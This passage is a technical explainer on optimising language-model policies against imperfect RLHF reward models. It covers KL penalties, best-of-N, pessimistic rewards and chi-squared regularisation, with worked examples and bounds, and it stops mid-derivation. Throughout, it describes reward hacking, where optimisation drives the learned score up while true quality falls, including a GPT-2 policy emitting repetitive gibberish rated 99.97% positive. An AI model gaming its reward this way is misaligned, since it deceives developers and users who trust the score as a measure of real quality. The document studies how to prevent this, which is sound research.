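# Does policy optimisation against an imperfect reward model need regularisation?

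## Reward models, greedy search, penalties and pessimism

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to human judgement. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022, and Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023.

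In reinforcement learning terms, the model being optimised is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The *reference policy* is the same model before optimisation, usually after supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples. The reward model's score is the *learned reward*, and the quality it is meant to estimate is the *true reward*. The two never match perfectly, because the reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons. Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation* when optimisation raises the learned reward while the true reward stays flat or falls.

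The usual safeguard is *regularisation*, which is any term or limit that keeps the policy from going wherever the learned reward is highest. This is usually a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to be pessimistic, so that it scores doubtful answers low. They argue that a policy can then maximise the score with no penalty or constraint, which is called *greedy search*. Whether greedy search is safe depends on how reward models go wrong and how penalties and pessimism each address those errors.

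### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a hidden reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

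If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is one point higher, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is two points higher, to 88%.

To fit such a model, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and adjust the weights to minimise

loss = − average of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

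over the comparisons in the data. If the response that the labeller chose leads by two points, the loss on that comparison is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied this loss to some 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it. Comparisons can therefore identify only relative rewards, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The loss also includes only responses that somebody compared. The score for any other response is an extrapolation from features it shares with the compared responses.

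The reliability of the extrapolation is easiest to assess in a linear reward model, r = η·φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features that the language model computes and η is the list of weights to learn. If the features of two compared responses differ by Δφ, and the reward model gives one response probability p of winning, the comparison adds p(1 − p)ΔφΔφᵀ to the Fisher information, the standard measure of how tightly data constrain a parameter. If the compared responses never differ on some feature, the comparisons provide no information about its weight, so a new response with a large value of that feature could get almost any score.

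### Why maximisation finds the errors

Labellers mostly compare samples from the reference policy and similar policies, so rare kinds of response hardly appear in the data. The error of an average over n observations shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a score based on one example is much less reliable than one based on a hundred. Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal this weakness, because those comparisons come from the same source. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) cites earlier work in which reward models trained on the same data behaved very differently once the inputs shifted.

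Some reward model errors are quite mundane. Stiennon and colleagues took human-written summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their reward model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the spoiled version about two times in three, while the one with 6.7 billion preferred the original three times in four.

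Even an unbiased reward model will, on average, overrate the response it scores highest. If N equally good responses have scores with independent, normally distributed errors of mean zero and standard deviation s, the top-scored response has an expected error of s·m_N, where m_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (about 1.5 for N = 10 and 2.5 for N = 100). Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general form as s√(1 − λ)·m_N, where λ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. Real differences therefore reduce the effect without removing it. If errors are larger for rare responses, rare responses fill the top of the ranking. Greedy search over all the texts a language model can produce makes N enormous.

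A model with the wrong shape can cause the same problem even when the data are not thin. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives a constructed example in which the data evenly cover treatment levels between 0 and 1. The true outcome is best at an intermediate level and zero at the maximum. A straight line fitted to these data is accurate on average, but it predicts the best outcome at the maximum level. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the error comes from the model's shape.

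During training, the score being optimised and the actual quality of the outputs diverge. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same divergence for models trained against a written list of grading criteria instead of a learned reward model. In its medical run, an independent "gold" score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score being optimised kept rising to 72%.

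### The KL penalty

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀. It is the average, over π's own responses, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], and it is zero when the two policies agree. The standard objective deducts a multiple of it from the learned reward r̂:

maximise over π: average of r̂(x, y) under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can be any distribution whatever, the objective has an exact solution:

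π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. As β grows, the policy returns to the reference. As β shrinks to zero, all probability moves to the highest-scoring response, which is greedy search. Real training only approximates this solution, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that also limits the size of each single update. That second limit slows the policy down but does not tie it to the reference.

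Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty to keep the policy varied and within the range where the reward model is valid. They also trained the language model GPT-2 without the penalty, rewarding it for continuing passages of fiction in ways that a sentiment classifier rated positive. It produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. An entropy bonus, which encourages variety but does not depend on the reference policy, led to different gibberish with the same score.

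This failure is only narrow evidence for regularisation, because the classifier had learned to judge sentiment in Amazon reviews, not coherence. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and described it as part of the task definition. A reward model trained on comparisons that included nonsense might have withstood more optimisation.

A small divergence limits the damage, whatever the errors are. If all the errors r̂ − r (learned minus true reward) lie in an interval of width M, then moving from π₀ to π changes the average error by at most M√(KL(π ‖ π₀) / 2). *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) derives this bound for this setting from Pinsker's inequality. The bound does not guarantee any improvement in true reward, and it can be very loose.

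### Best-of-N

One can also exploit a reward model without training the policy at all. In *best-of-N* sampling, a program draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The procedure contains no penalty, yet it cannot stray arbitrarily far for a given N. Its divergence from the reference policy is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Stiennon and colleagues, like many after them, used the formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It comes close to exact when every single response is so improbable that N draws hardly ever repeat one. With just two equally likely responses the real divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

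Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied best-of-N to school mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy peaked at 78.9% and fell to 71.2% by N = 512. Such a peak is common but not inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A learned reward that overstates every response by the same constant does no harm, because it still ranks the responses correctly.

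### Pessimism

A *plug-in estimate* is the learned reward used as it stands. A *pessimistic reward* lowers it where the data leave the reward uncertain:

pessimistic reward = r̂(x, y) − c · u(x, y),

where u measures the uncertainty about that response and c sets how heavily it counts. Ideally the result is a lower bound on the true reward. Greedy search is then safe in a definite sense. The response it picks has a true reward at least as high as its pessimistic score, and that score is at least as high as the pessimistic score of any alternative. The choice can therefore fall short of a good alternative by no more than the gap between that alternative's true reward and its pessimistic score. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than the deduction, in either direction, that gap is at most twice the deduction on the alternative, which is small if the data say a lot about it. With the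 plug-in estimate this argument is not available, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, note that guarantees for greedy search then typically require data that cover every candidate policy.

Pessimism and the KL penalty act on different things. The KL penalty depends on how much more probable a response has become, however certain its reward is, so it can penalise a correct solution in unusual wording just as it does nonsense. Pessimism deducts from the reward according to how uncertain it is, which can in principle spare the correct solution if the features that make it good are well represented in the data.

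The uncertainty u is hard to measure for a neural network. Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and use its prediction error on a new response as the uncertainty. Xu and colleagues build pessimism into the reward model by training it against the responses that best-of-N selects. Neither procedure guarantees a lower bound for a real language model.

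### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 1.0 |

The reward model is exactly right about A and B, which make up 99% of the reference policy's answers, but badly wrong about C. The best possible policy always answers B and earns a reward of 0.7.

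| Method | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 | 0.583 | 0.573 |
| Greedy search | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.425 | 0.538 | 0.037 | 0.626 | 0.589 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.121 | 0.580 | 0.299 | 0.765 | 0.467 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.078 | 0.873 | 0.049 | 0.699 | 0.650 |
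| Best-of-100 | 0.000 | 0.366 | 0.634 | 0.890 | 0.256 |

Greedy search selects C, which has a true reward of zero. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 raises the true reward slightly, from 0.573 under the reference policy to about 0.589. With β = 0.1 the true reward falls to 0.467, although the learned reward rises. This happens because C becomes more likely relative to B as β falls. In the exact solution, the odds of C against B are (0.01/0.39) · exp(0.3/β), which is 0.07 at β = 0.3 and 0.52 at β = 0.1, and exceeds one when β is below about 0.08. Any β that shifts probability from A to B increases the probability of C by a larger factor than that of B. No value of β raises the true reward above 0.589.

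Best-of-N does better here at its best setting, N = 5, because it uses only the ranking of the scores and ignores how far C is ahead. With N = 100, the sample usually contains a C, so the advantage disappears.

Suppose the data contain 100 responses in the reference proportions (60 of A, 39 of B and one of C), and we deduct c/√count from each learned reward. With c = 0.4, the scores are 0.448 for A, 0.636 for B and 0.600 for C, so greedy search picks B and earns the full 0.7, which no KL penalty achieved. With c = 0.3, the scores are 0.461, 0.652 and 0.700, so greedy search picks C and earns 0.

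In this example, pessimism works only if the deduction is large enough, and it fails abruptly when c falls below about 0.36. If c rises above about 6.4, A overtakes B and the policy earns 0.5, less than the reference. The setting of 0.4 succeeds partly by luck, because it still scores C at 0.6, far above its true reward of 0. A valid lower bound would need c to be at least 1, but whoever chooses c does not know the true rewards.

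Yu and colleagues found a similar but more gradual dependence on strength. They mixed their uncertainty score with the learned reward in different proportions. Accuracy at N = 512 was 71.2% with no weight on uncertainty, 72.5% with a weight of 0.2, and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8.

Caution can also reduce the true reward. Suppose C's true reward is 1.0. The deduction with c = 0.4 still selects B and loses 0.3, while the weaker deduction, which was disastrous before, now selects C, the best response. A single observation of C is not enough to tell whether it is good or bad. The KL penalty has the same problem, since at β = 0.3 the policy gives C less than 4% of the time in either case.

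The example's results also depend on the error being in the reward for the rarest response. Wahi computes a case with five possible outputs where the error is instead in the reward for the most common one, which has a reference probability of one half, a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 0.90. Stronger optimisation then lowers the average true reward from its starting value of 0.31, both along the path of KL-penalised solutions and under best-of-N. Count-based deductions would not prevent this, because the most common response gets the smallest deduction. Labellers with a shared bias could produce this kind of error.

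The reward hacking that researchers have documented looks more like the first case. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) examined four language models' responses to prompts from 15 datasets and found that hacked responses were clear outliers compared with those of the supervised model. The paper identified these outliers using its own reward model's internal representation, and errors on ordinary-looking responses would be harder to notice this way.

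### Three separate questions

Arguments about regularisation often run together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether optimisation needs a safeguard depends on where the reward model's errors are and how well the data cover the responses that optimisation can reach. With the plug-in estimate in the example, a safeguard is needed. If the reward model had scored C at 0.6, greedy search would have picked B without one.

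If policy optimisation does need a safeguard, Xu and colleagues say it doesn't have to be a penalty on the policy. The deduction with c = 0.4 supports their view, but the one with c = 0.3 shows that a deduction isn't guaranteed to work just because it is called pessimistic.

Huang and colleagues consider a KL penalty on the policy too weak and propose adding a chi-squared penalty, which rises much faster as probability ratios grow. Greedy search in the example multiplies the probability of C by a hundred, which is the kind of change they want to discourage.

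Evidence on one question settles little about the others. If a training run collapses without a KL penalty, the plug-in reward needed some protection, but a different penalty or a better reward might also have worked. A run that succeeds with a pessimistic reward and no penalty shows that the penalty was unnecessary for that reward and task, but it is not evidence for greedy search on an ordinary reward.

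## Theory: how data coverage decides whether greedy search is safe

A reward model can be accurate on the reference policy's responses but badly wrong about the responses that optimisation makes common. An inequality from the theory of *offline reinforcement learning*, which studies how to choose actions using only a fixed dataset, limits how wrong the reward model can be.

### The coverage inequality

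Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses:

ε² = average of (r̂(x, y) − r(x, y))² under π₀.

Training keeps this number low, because the labelled responses mostly come from the reference policy or something close to it. The *coverage coefficient* of another policy π measures how much the data say about that policy:

C(π) = average of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) under π = Σ π(y | x)² / π₀(y | x).

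A high coefficient means poor coverage. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1, and every other policy has a higher one. If a policy always gives the same response, its coefficient is one divided by the probability that the reference policy gives that response. If the reference policy solves a problem one time in ten, a policy that samples only from the reference policy's correct answers has a coefficient of 10.

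To bound the average error under π, multiply and divide each term by √π₀:

Σ π · |r̂ − r| = Σ (π / √π₀) · (√π₀ · |r̂ − r|).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Here those sums are C(π) and ε², so

average of |r̂ − r| under π ≤ √(C(π) · ε²).

In the three-response example, the policy that always answers C has a coverage coefficient of 1/0.01 = 100. The reward model is off by 1 on C and correct on the other two responses, so ε² = 0.01. The bound is √(100 × 0.01) = 1.0, which equals the actual error. For the policy that always answers B, the coefficient is about 2.6 and the bound is 0.16, although the reward model makes no error on B. The KL-penalised policy with β = 0.1 has a coefficient of 9.8 and a bound of 0.31, and its actual error is 0.30.

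The bound is exact when the size of the error is proportional to π/π₀, which means the policy has moved towards the responses that the reward model gets wrong. This would be a coincidence if the policy were chosen without using the learned reward. But greedy search moves towards responses with high learned rewards, so it tends to move towards overrated ones.

A small ε² therefore gives little protection by itself. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) shows that low training error does not guarantee low *regret*, the true reward that a policy loses relative to a better one. Suppose the reward model's only error is to overrate a worthless response by 1, and the reference policy gives that response with probability ε². The mean squared error is then ε², but greedy search can still lose almost a full point, however small ε² is. With ε² = 0.0001, the reference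 policy gives this response once in 10,000 samples on average, and a test on 1,000 held-out responses would miss it about nine times in ten.

If every response has a reference probability of at least p, no coverage coefficient exceeds 1/p, and greedy search is safe once ε² is small compared with p. This condition is reasonable for a choice among three fixed answers but unrealistic for free text. If a language model gives each token of a 100-token reply a probability of one half, the whole reply has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and ε² would have to be much smaller than that.

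### All-policy and single-policy coverage

Let π̂ be the policy that optimisation returns and π* a good policy to compare it with. Write J for a policy's average true reward and Ĵ for its average learned reward. The regret splits into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

Greedy search maximises Ĵ, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. What remains is the amount by which the reward model underrates π* plus the amount by which it overrates π̂. By the coverage inequality,

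regret ≤ √(C(π*) · ε²) + √(C(π̂) · ε²).

C(π*) is small if the data cover the good policy. Nobody can bound C(π̂) in advance, because π̂ depends on where the reward model's errors are. A general guarantee for greedy search therefore has to assume *all-policy coverage*, meaning the data cover every policy the search might return.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) derives a decomposition of this kind for tasks with many successive decisions. It calls the overrating of π̂ "spurious correlation", which is the winner's curse applied to whole policies.

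Their remedy reverses a familiar device. Algorithms that can collect new data often add a bonus to uncertain options, because trying an overrated option reveals the mistake. With fixed data there is no such correction, so Jin and colleagues deduct the bonus instead. If the deduction Γ(x, y) is at least as large as the error |r̂ − r| for every response, the earlier argument for pessimistic rewards carries over to whole policies:

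regret ≤ 2 · average of Γ under π*.

This bound needs only *single-policy coverage*, which means the data must cover the good policy but can cover bad ones poorly. π* can also be the reference policy, which has the best possible coverage. Huang and colleagues point out in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that a method with this guarantee is therefore never much worse than the reference policy. Greedy search has no such guarantee, as the three-response example showed.

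For rewards that are linear in a list of features φ, Jin and colleagues give an explicit deduction:

Γ(x, y) = s · √(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ),

where s is a scaling factor and Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the data. The deduction is small if the data contain plenty of variation in the directions of the response's features, even if that exact response never appeared. Any practical use with text needs this property, since almost every long response is new. They also proved that no method can improve on the resulting guarantee by more than factors depending on the number of features and the number of steps. The theorem assumes that the features are known and the true reward really is linear in them, which for a neural reward model is a big assumption.

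Greedy search can fail even when the data cover the best option well. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a *bandit*, a choice among options whose average payoffs are unknown. The best option always pays 0.5. Each of the others pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so it averages 0.25. Suppose the best option supplies over 90% of the data and ten others appear once each. There is a 94% chance that at least one of those ten has paid 1, in which case greedy search picks such an option and loses 0.25 on average. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that for every sample size of at least 500, there is a bandit where the best option is expected to supply at least 91% of the data and greedy search still loses almost 0.3 on average.

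The pessimistic rule deducts √(log(2k/δ) / 2n) from the average payoff of an option seen n times, where k is the number of options and δ is a small failure probability. If the best option is expected to make up at least 1/C of the N observations, the expected regret is of order √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor. No method can guarantee a better rate if that expected share may be one half or less.

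If the best option is sure to supply more than half of the data, choosing the most common option is better still, because the chance of a mistake then shrinks exponentially with N. The pessimistic rule makes the same choice when its deduction is very strong, and amounts to greedy search when the deduction is very weak. No single strength is optimal in both situations. In their analysis of problems with two or more contexts, however, which is closer to a language model answering different prompts, the pessimistic rule reaches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors, whatever the best option's share of the data.

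### When the best option is the rare one

These guarantees favour pessimism because they judge methods on problems where the data cover a good option. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed that restriction. They studied rules for bandits that choose the option with the highest value of

average observed payoff + α/√n,

where n is again the number of observations of that option. A negative α makes the rule pessimistic, α = 0 makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic. They compared the rules by *minimax regret*, the largest regret over all problems with the same numbers of observations.

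By this standard all three kinds of rule are optimal up to a logarithmic factor. No rule can guarantee a regret below the order of 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of observations of the least-observed option, and every α within the usual confidence range comes close to that bound. This is because greedy and optimistic rules choose the least-observed option, like C in the three-response example, when it looks good but is bad, and pessimistic rules pass over it when it is the best choice.

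The rules still differ greatly on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues' bound for the pessimistic rule is small whenever there is one good, well-observed option. For the greedy rule's bound to be small, every option worse than that one must also be well observed. This is a slightly weaker condition than all-policy coverage, since better options may appear rarely in the data. The optimistic rule needs plenty of data on all the worse options but doesn't need any on the good one.

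With two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each do best on half of the simulated problems. With more options, the pessimistic rule usually does best. If the data concentrate on five of ten options, chosen at random, the pessimistic rule has a lower regret bound than the optimistic rule with a probability of at least 99.6%. In simulations that measured regret itself, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best approached 100% as the number of options grew.

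Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule stays within a constant factor of the best achievable regret on every problem. They justify pessimism by another criterion, which divides a rule's regret by how hard it would be to estimate the best option's value even if one knew which option was best. The pessimistic rule's worst-case ratio grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, while the greedy and optimistic rules can do arbitrarily worse.

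The weighting prioritises problems where the data are informative about the best option. That seems right for most chat prompts, where a supervised model already gives good answers fairly often. It is less clearly right for a hard mathematics problem that the reference policy solves once in 10,000 attempts, because the data may contain almost no information about correct solutions.

### A floor for every method

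Even with good coverage, an imperfect reward model limits what any method can achieve. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) derives this limit for methods that leave the language model unchanged and only choose among its responses. For a given prompt, such a method can draw responses from the reference policy and look up each one's learned reward and reference probability, but not its true reward.

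They proved that for every such method, and every C from 16 up to the largest coefficient possible, there is a problem with mean squared error at most ε² and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C on which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, this floor is 0.01.

In the proof, the learned reward is zero for every response, so it gives the method no guidance. The method must still produce some distribution π̂, and one can choose the true reward afterwards. If π̂ has a coverage coefficient above C/8, one can make the true reward low on the responses π̂ favours more than the reference policy does, so that staying at the reference policy would have been better. If the coefficient is smaller, one can make the true reward high for a more distant policy, with a coefficient between C/2 and C. In both cases, the learned reward has a mean squared error of at most ε²,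 so the method can lose at least the stated amount however far it moves from the reference policy.

### Best-of-N against the floor

Best-of-N is greedy search over N random samples from the reference policy, so N limits how far it can move from that policy. It can return a response only if that response was sampled, which happens with probability at most N times the response's reference probability. Its coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and by the coverage inequality its average reward error is at most √(N · ε²).

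A small N has a cost as well, because the sample may contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's responses. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects. If R is the range of possible rewards and N is at least of order C(π*) · log(R/ε), then, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ R · C(π*) · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²).

For example, suppose the coverage coefficient is 10, ε = 0.01 (so ε² = 0.0001), R = 1 and the constants are all 1.

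| N | Loss from too small a sample | Loss from overoptimisation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 277 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two losses are equal at N = 277. At N = 10,000 the bound is as large as the reward range, so it guarantees nothing.

The harm from a large N is real, not just a weakness of the bound. Huang and colleagues proved that for every sufficiently large N, there are problems where the comparison policy has a small coverage coefficient but the regret is still at least of order √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. This regret comes from responses that the reward model overrates and that are rare under the reference policy but turn up once N is large.

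Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives a good response, worth 0.99, one time in ten. Once in 10,000 it gives a worthless response that the reward model scores at 1. All other responses are worth nothing, and the reward model scores them correctly. This matches the numbers above, with ε² = 0.0001 and a coefficient of 10 for always giving the good response. Best-of-10,000 picks the overrated response 63% of the time and loses about 0.63 on average. Best-of-277 picks it less than 3% of the time and loses about 0.03, much less than its bound of 0.33. At N = 277, a smaller error on a more common response does more damage.

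Tuning N doesn't solve this in general. For every N, there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient where best-of-N has regret of at least order ε^(2/3), again up to logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.01, ε^(2/3) is about 0.046, whereas the lower bound for all methods is proportional to ε.

Best-of-N does much better under *uniform coverage*, which limits the largest value of π*/π₀ instead of its average. If this largest value is C∞, an N of about C∞ · log(R/ε) gives a regret of order √(C∞ · ε² · log(R/ε)). With C∞ = 10 and the other numbers as before, N is 46 and the bound is about 0.07. Tasks with simply right or wrong answers fit this case, because the natural comparison policy is the reference policy restricted to right answers. This policy raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so the average and largest ratios are equal.

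### InferenceTimePessimism

In best-of-N, one number sets both the size of the search and the strength of the regularisation. Huang and colleagues separate the two in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which uses a sample size N and a penalty strength β:

1. Draw N responses from the reference policy and score them with the learned reward.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(r̂ − λ, 0)/β over the sample is 1.
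3. Give each response the weight w = max(r̂ − λ, 0)/β, and compute M = (R − λ)/β, the largest weight possible.
4. Go through a second sample of N responses in order, accept each with probability w/M, and return the first one accepted.
5. If the algorithm accepts none of them, return one further draw from the reference policy.

The algorithm approximately samples from the distribution π₀ · w, which maximises the average learned reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence (C(π) − 1)/2. It can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most M, so a single high-scoring response cannot dominate the output unless β is very small.

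The coverage inequality explains why a penalty on the policy counts as pessimism here. A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so √(C(π) · ε²) ≤ βC(π)/2 + ε²/(2β). Therefore

J(π) ≥ Ĵ(π) − βC(π)/2 − ε²/(2β).

Apart from constants, the right-hand side is the penalised objective. Maximising it means maximising a lower bound on the policy's average true reward, even though no individual response gets a lower score. By the same steps as before,

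regret ≤ √(C(π*) · ε²) + βC(π*)/2 + ε²/(2β).

With β = √(ε²/C(π*)), this is 2√(C(π*) · ε²), which matches the floor up to a constant. Huang and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for the actual algorithm, provided N is at least of order R/β times a logarithmic factor. With a coverage coefficient of 10, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is about 0.03 up to constants, compared with 0.33 for best-of-277. A larger N takes more computation but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

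The improvement requires more draws than best-of-277. In this illustration β is about 0.003, so the algorithm needs about 300 draws multiplied by the logarithmic factor. Some of these draws are unavoidable, since Huang and colleagues also proved that any method needs on the order of 1/ε draws, here 100, to reach the floor. The right β also depends on C(π*) and ε, which nobody knows in practice.

In the three-response example, the formula gives β ≈ 0.06 if the comparison policy always answers B. The target distribution then puts 93% probability on B and 7% on C, for a true reward of 0.650. The best setting, β = 0.083, gives 0.658, slightly more than best-of-5. At β = 0.003 or below, the policy always answers C, as greedy search does.

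### Experiments with InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They used four reward models. The smallest was OASST, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest was ARMO-RM. For each prompt they generated about 20,000 responses and resampled from these to compare InferenceTimePessimism with best-of-N, using 8,192 responses for each method. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference policy, with InferenceTimePessimism first and best-of-N second.

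| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 0.9 / −5.6 | 4.2 / −12.1 | 10.3 / −20.1 |
| GEMMA-RM | 5.6 / 4.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 46.2 / 47.5 |
| LLAMA-RM | 12.0 / 12.1 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 129.6 / 133.1 |
| ARMO-RM | 12.4 / 13.1 | 53.2 / 63.7 | 91.4 / 102.1 |

With OASST, best-of-8,192 made all three results worse than no selection, and the pessimistic method avoided this. With the stronger reward models, the pessimistic method's advantage mostly vanished or reversed. The largest reversal on GSM8K was for Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM, where best-of-N raised accuracy by 63.7% and the pessimistic method by 53.2%. The standard errors there are below two points, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Many of the other differences could be noise, especially on MMLU, where the standard errors are about 5 to 11 points.

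The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is well tuned, as their theory predicts for these tasks, where answers are either right or wrong. A small trial on AlpacaEval-2.0, which scores open-ended answers by comparison, was too noisy to separate the methods. The experiments therefore support the warning about large N with a weak reward model, but they don't test the case where the theory predicts that pessimism beats a well-tuned best-of-N.

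The position of ARMO-RM's errors in its ranking may explain the results with that model. Huang and colleagues plotted its scores for one GSM8K prompt and found that the highest-scoring incorrect response scored below the highest-scoring correct one. For that prompt, best-of-N returns a correct answer once N is large enough, regardless of errors further down the ranking. The coverage inequality does not account for such cases because ε² counts underrated and overrated responses alike, whereas only overrated responses can make greedy search fail when a good response already has a high score.

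## Theory: when a KL penalty is too weak

The coverage coefficient averages probability ratios, while the KL divergence averages their logarithms. The logarithm is 4.6 for a response that has become 100 times as probable, and only 9.2 for one that has become 10,000 times as probable. A policy can therefore have a modest KL divergence and a very large coverage coefficient. C(π) is always at least exp(KL), because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. If a policy is 10 nats from the reference (nats are the units of KL divergence with natural logarithms), its coverage coefficient is at least 22,026, and the coverage inequality's limit on the average reward error is at least 148ε.

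### Exponential and linear reweighting

A KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor proportional to exp(r̂/β). With a chi-squared penalty, as in InferenceTimePessimism, the factor is max(r̂ − λ, 0)/β, which is zero below the threshold λ and rises only linearly above it.

Huang and colleagues show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that, for rewards between 0 and R, a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength β can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference model. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength lowers this limit to about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limits are 22,026 and 11. Halving β raises them to 485 million and 21.

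In the three-response example (A and B are common and correctly scored, and C is rare, worthless and overrated), the two penalties give these policies:

| Penalty | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.3 (about the best) | 0.425 | 0.538 | 0.037 | 0.589 |
| KL, β = 0.215 | 0.355 | 0.585 | 0.060 | 0.587 |
| KL, β = 0.075 | 0.043 | 0.399 | 0.558 | 0.301 |
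| Chi-squared, β = 0.083 (the best) | 0 | 0.940 | 0.060 | 0.658 |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.021 | 0 | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.585 |

At β = 0.215 the KL penalty gives C 6% of the probability, the same as the best chi-squared penalty, but it leaves A with 35%, while chi-squared leaves A with none. The KL penalty would need a much smaller β to remove A, and C would have most of the probability before β got that small. The chi-squared penalty is also less sensitive to bad tuning. At a quarter of its best strength it still earns 0.585, while the KL penalty earns 0.301 at a quarter of its own.

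The cut-off can also do harm. If A were the best response but the reward model had underrated it, the chi-squared policy would never give A.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Developers could use a chi-squared penalty with an ordinary reward model and PPO. Huang and colleagues instead build it into *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. DPO takes the exact KL-penalised solution and solves it for the reward:

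r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

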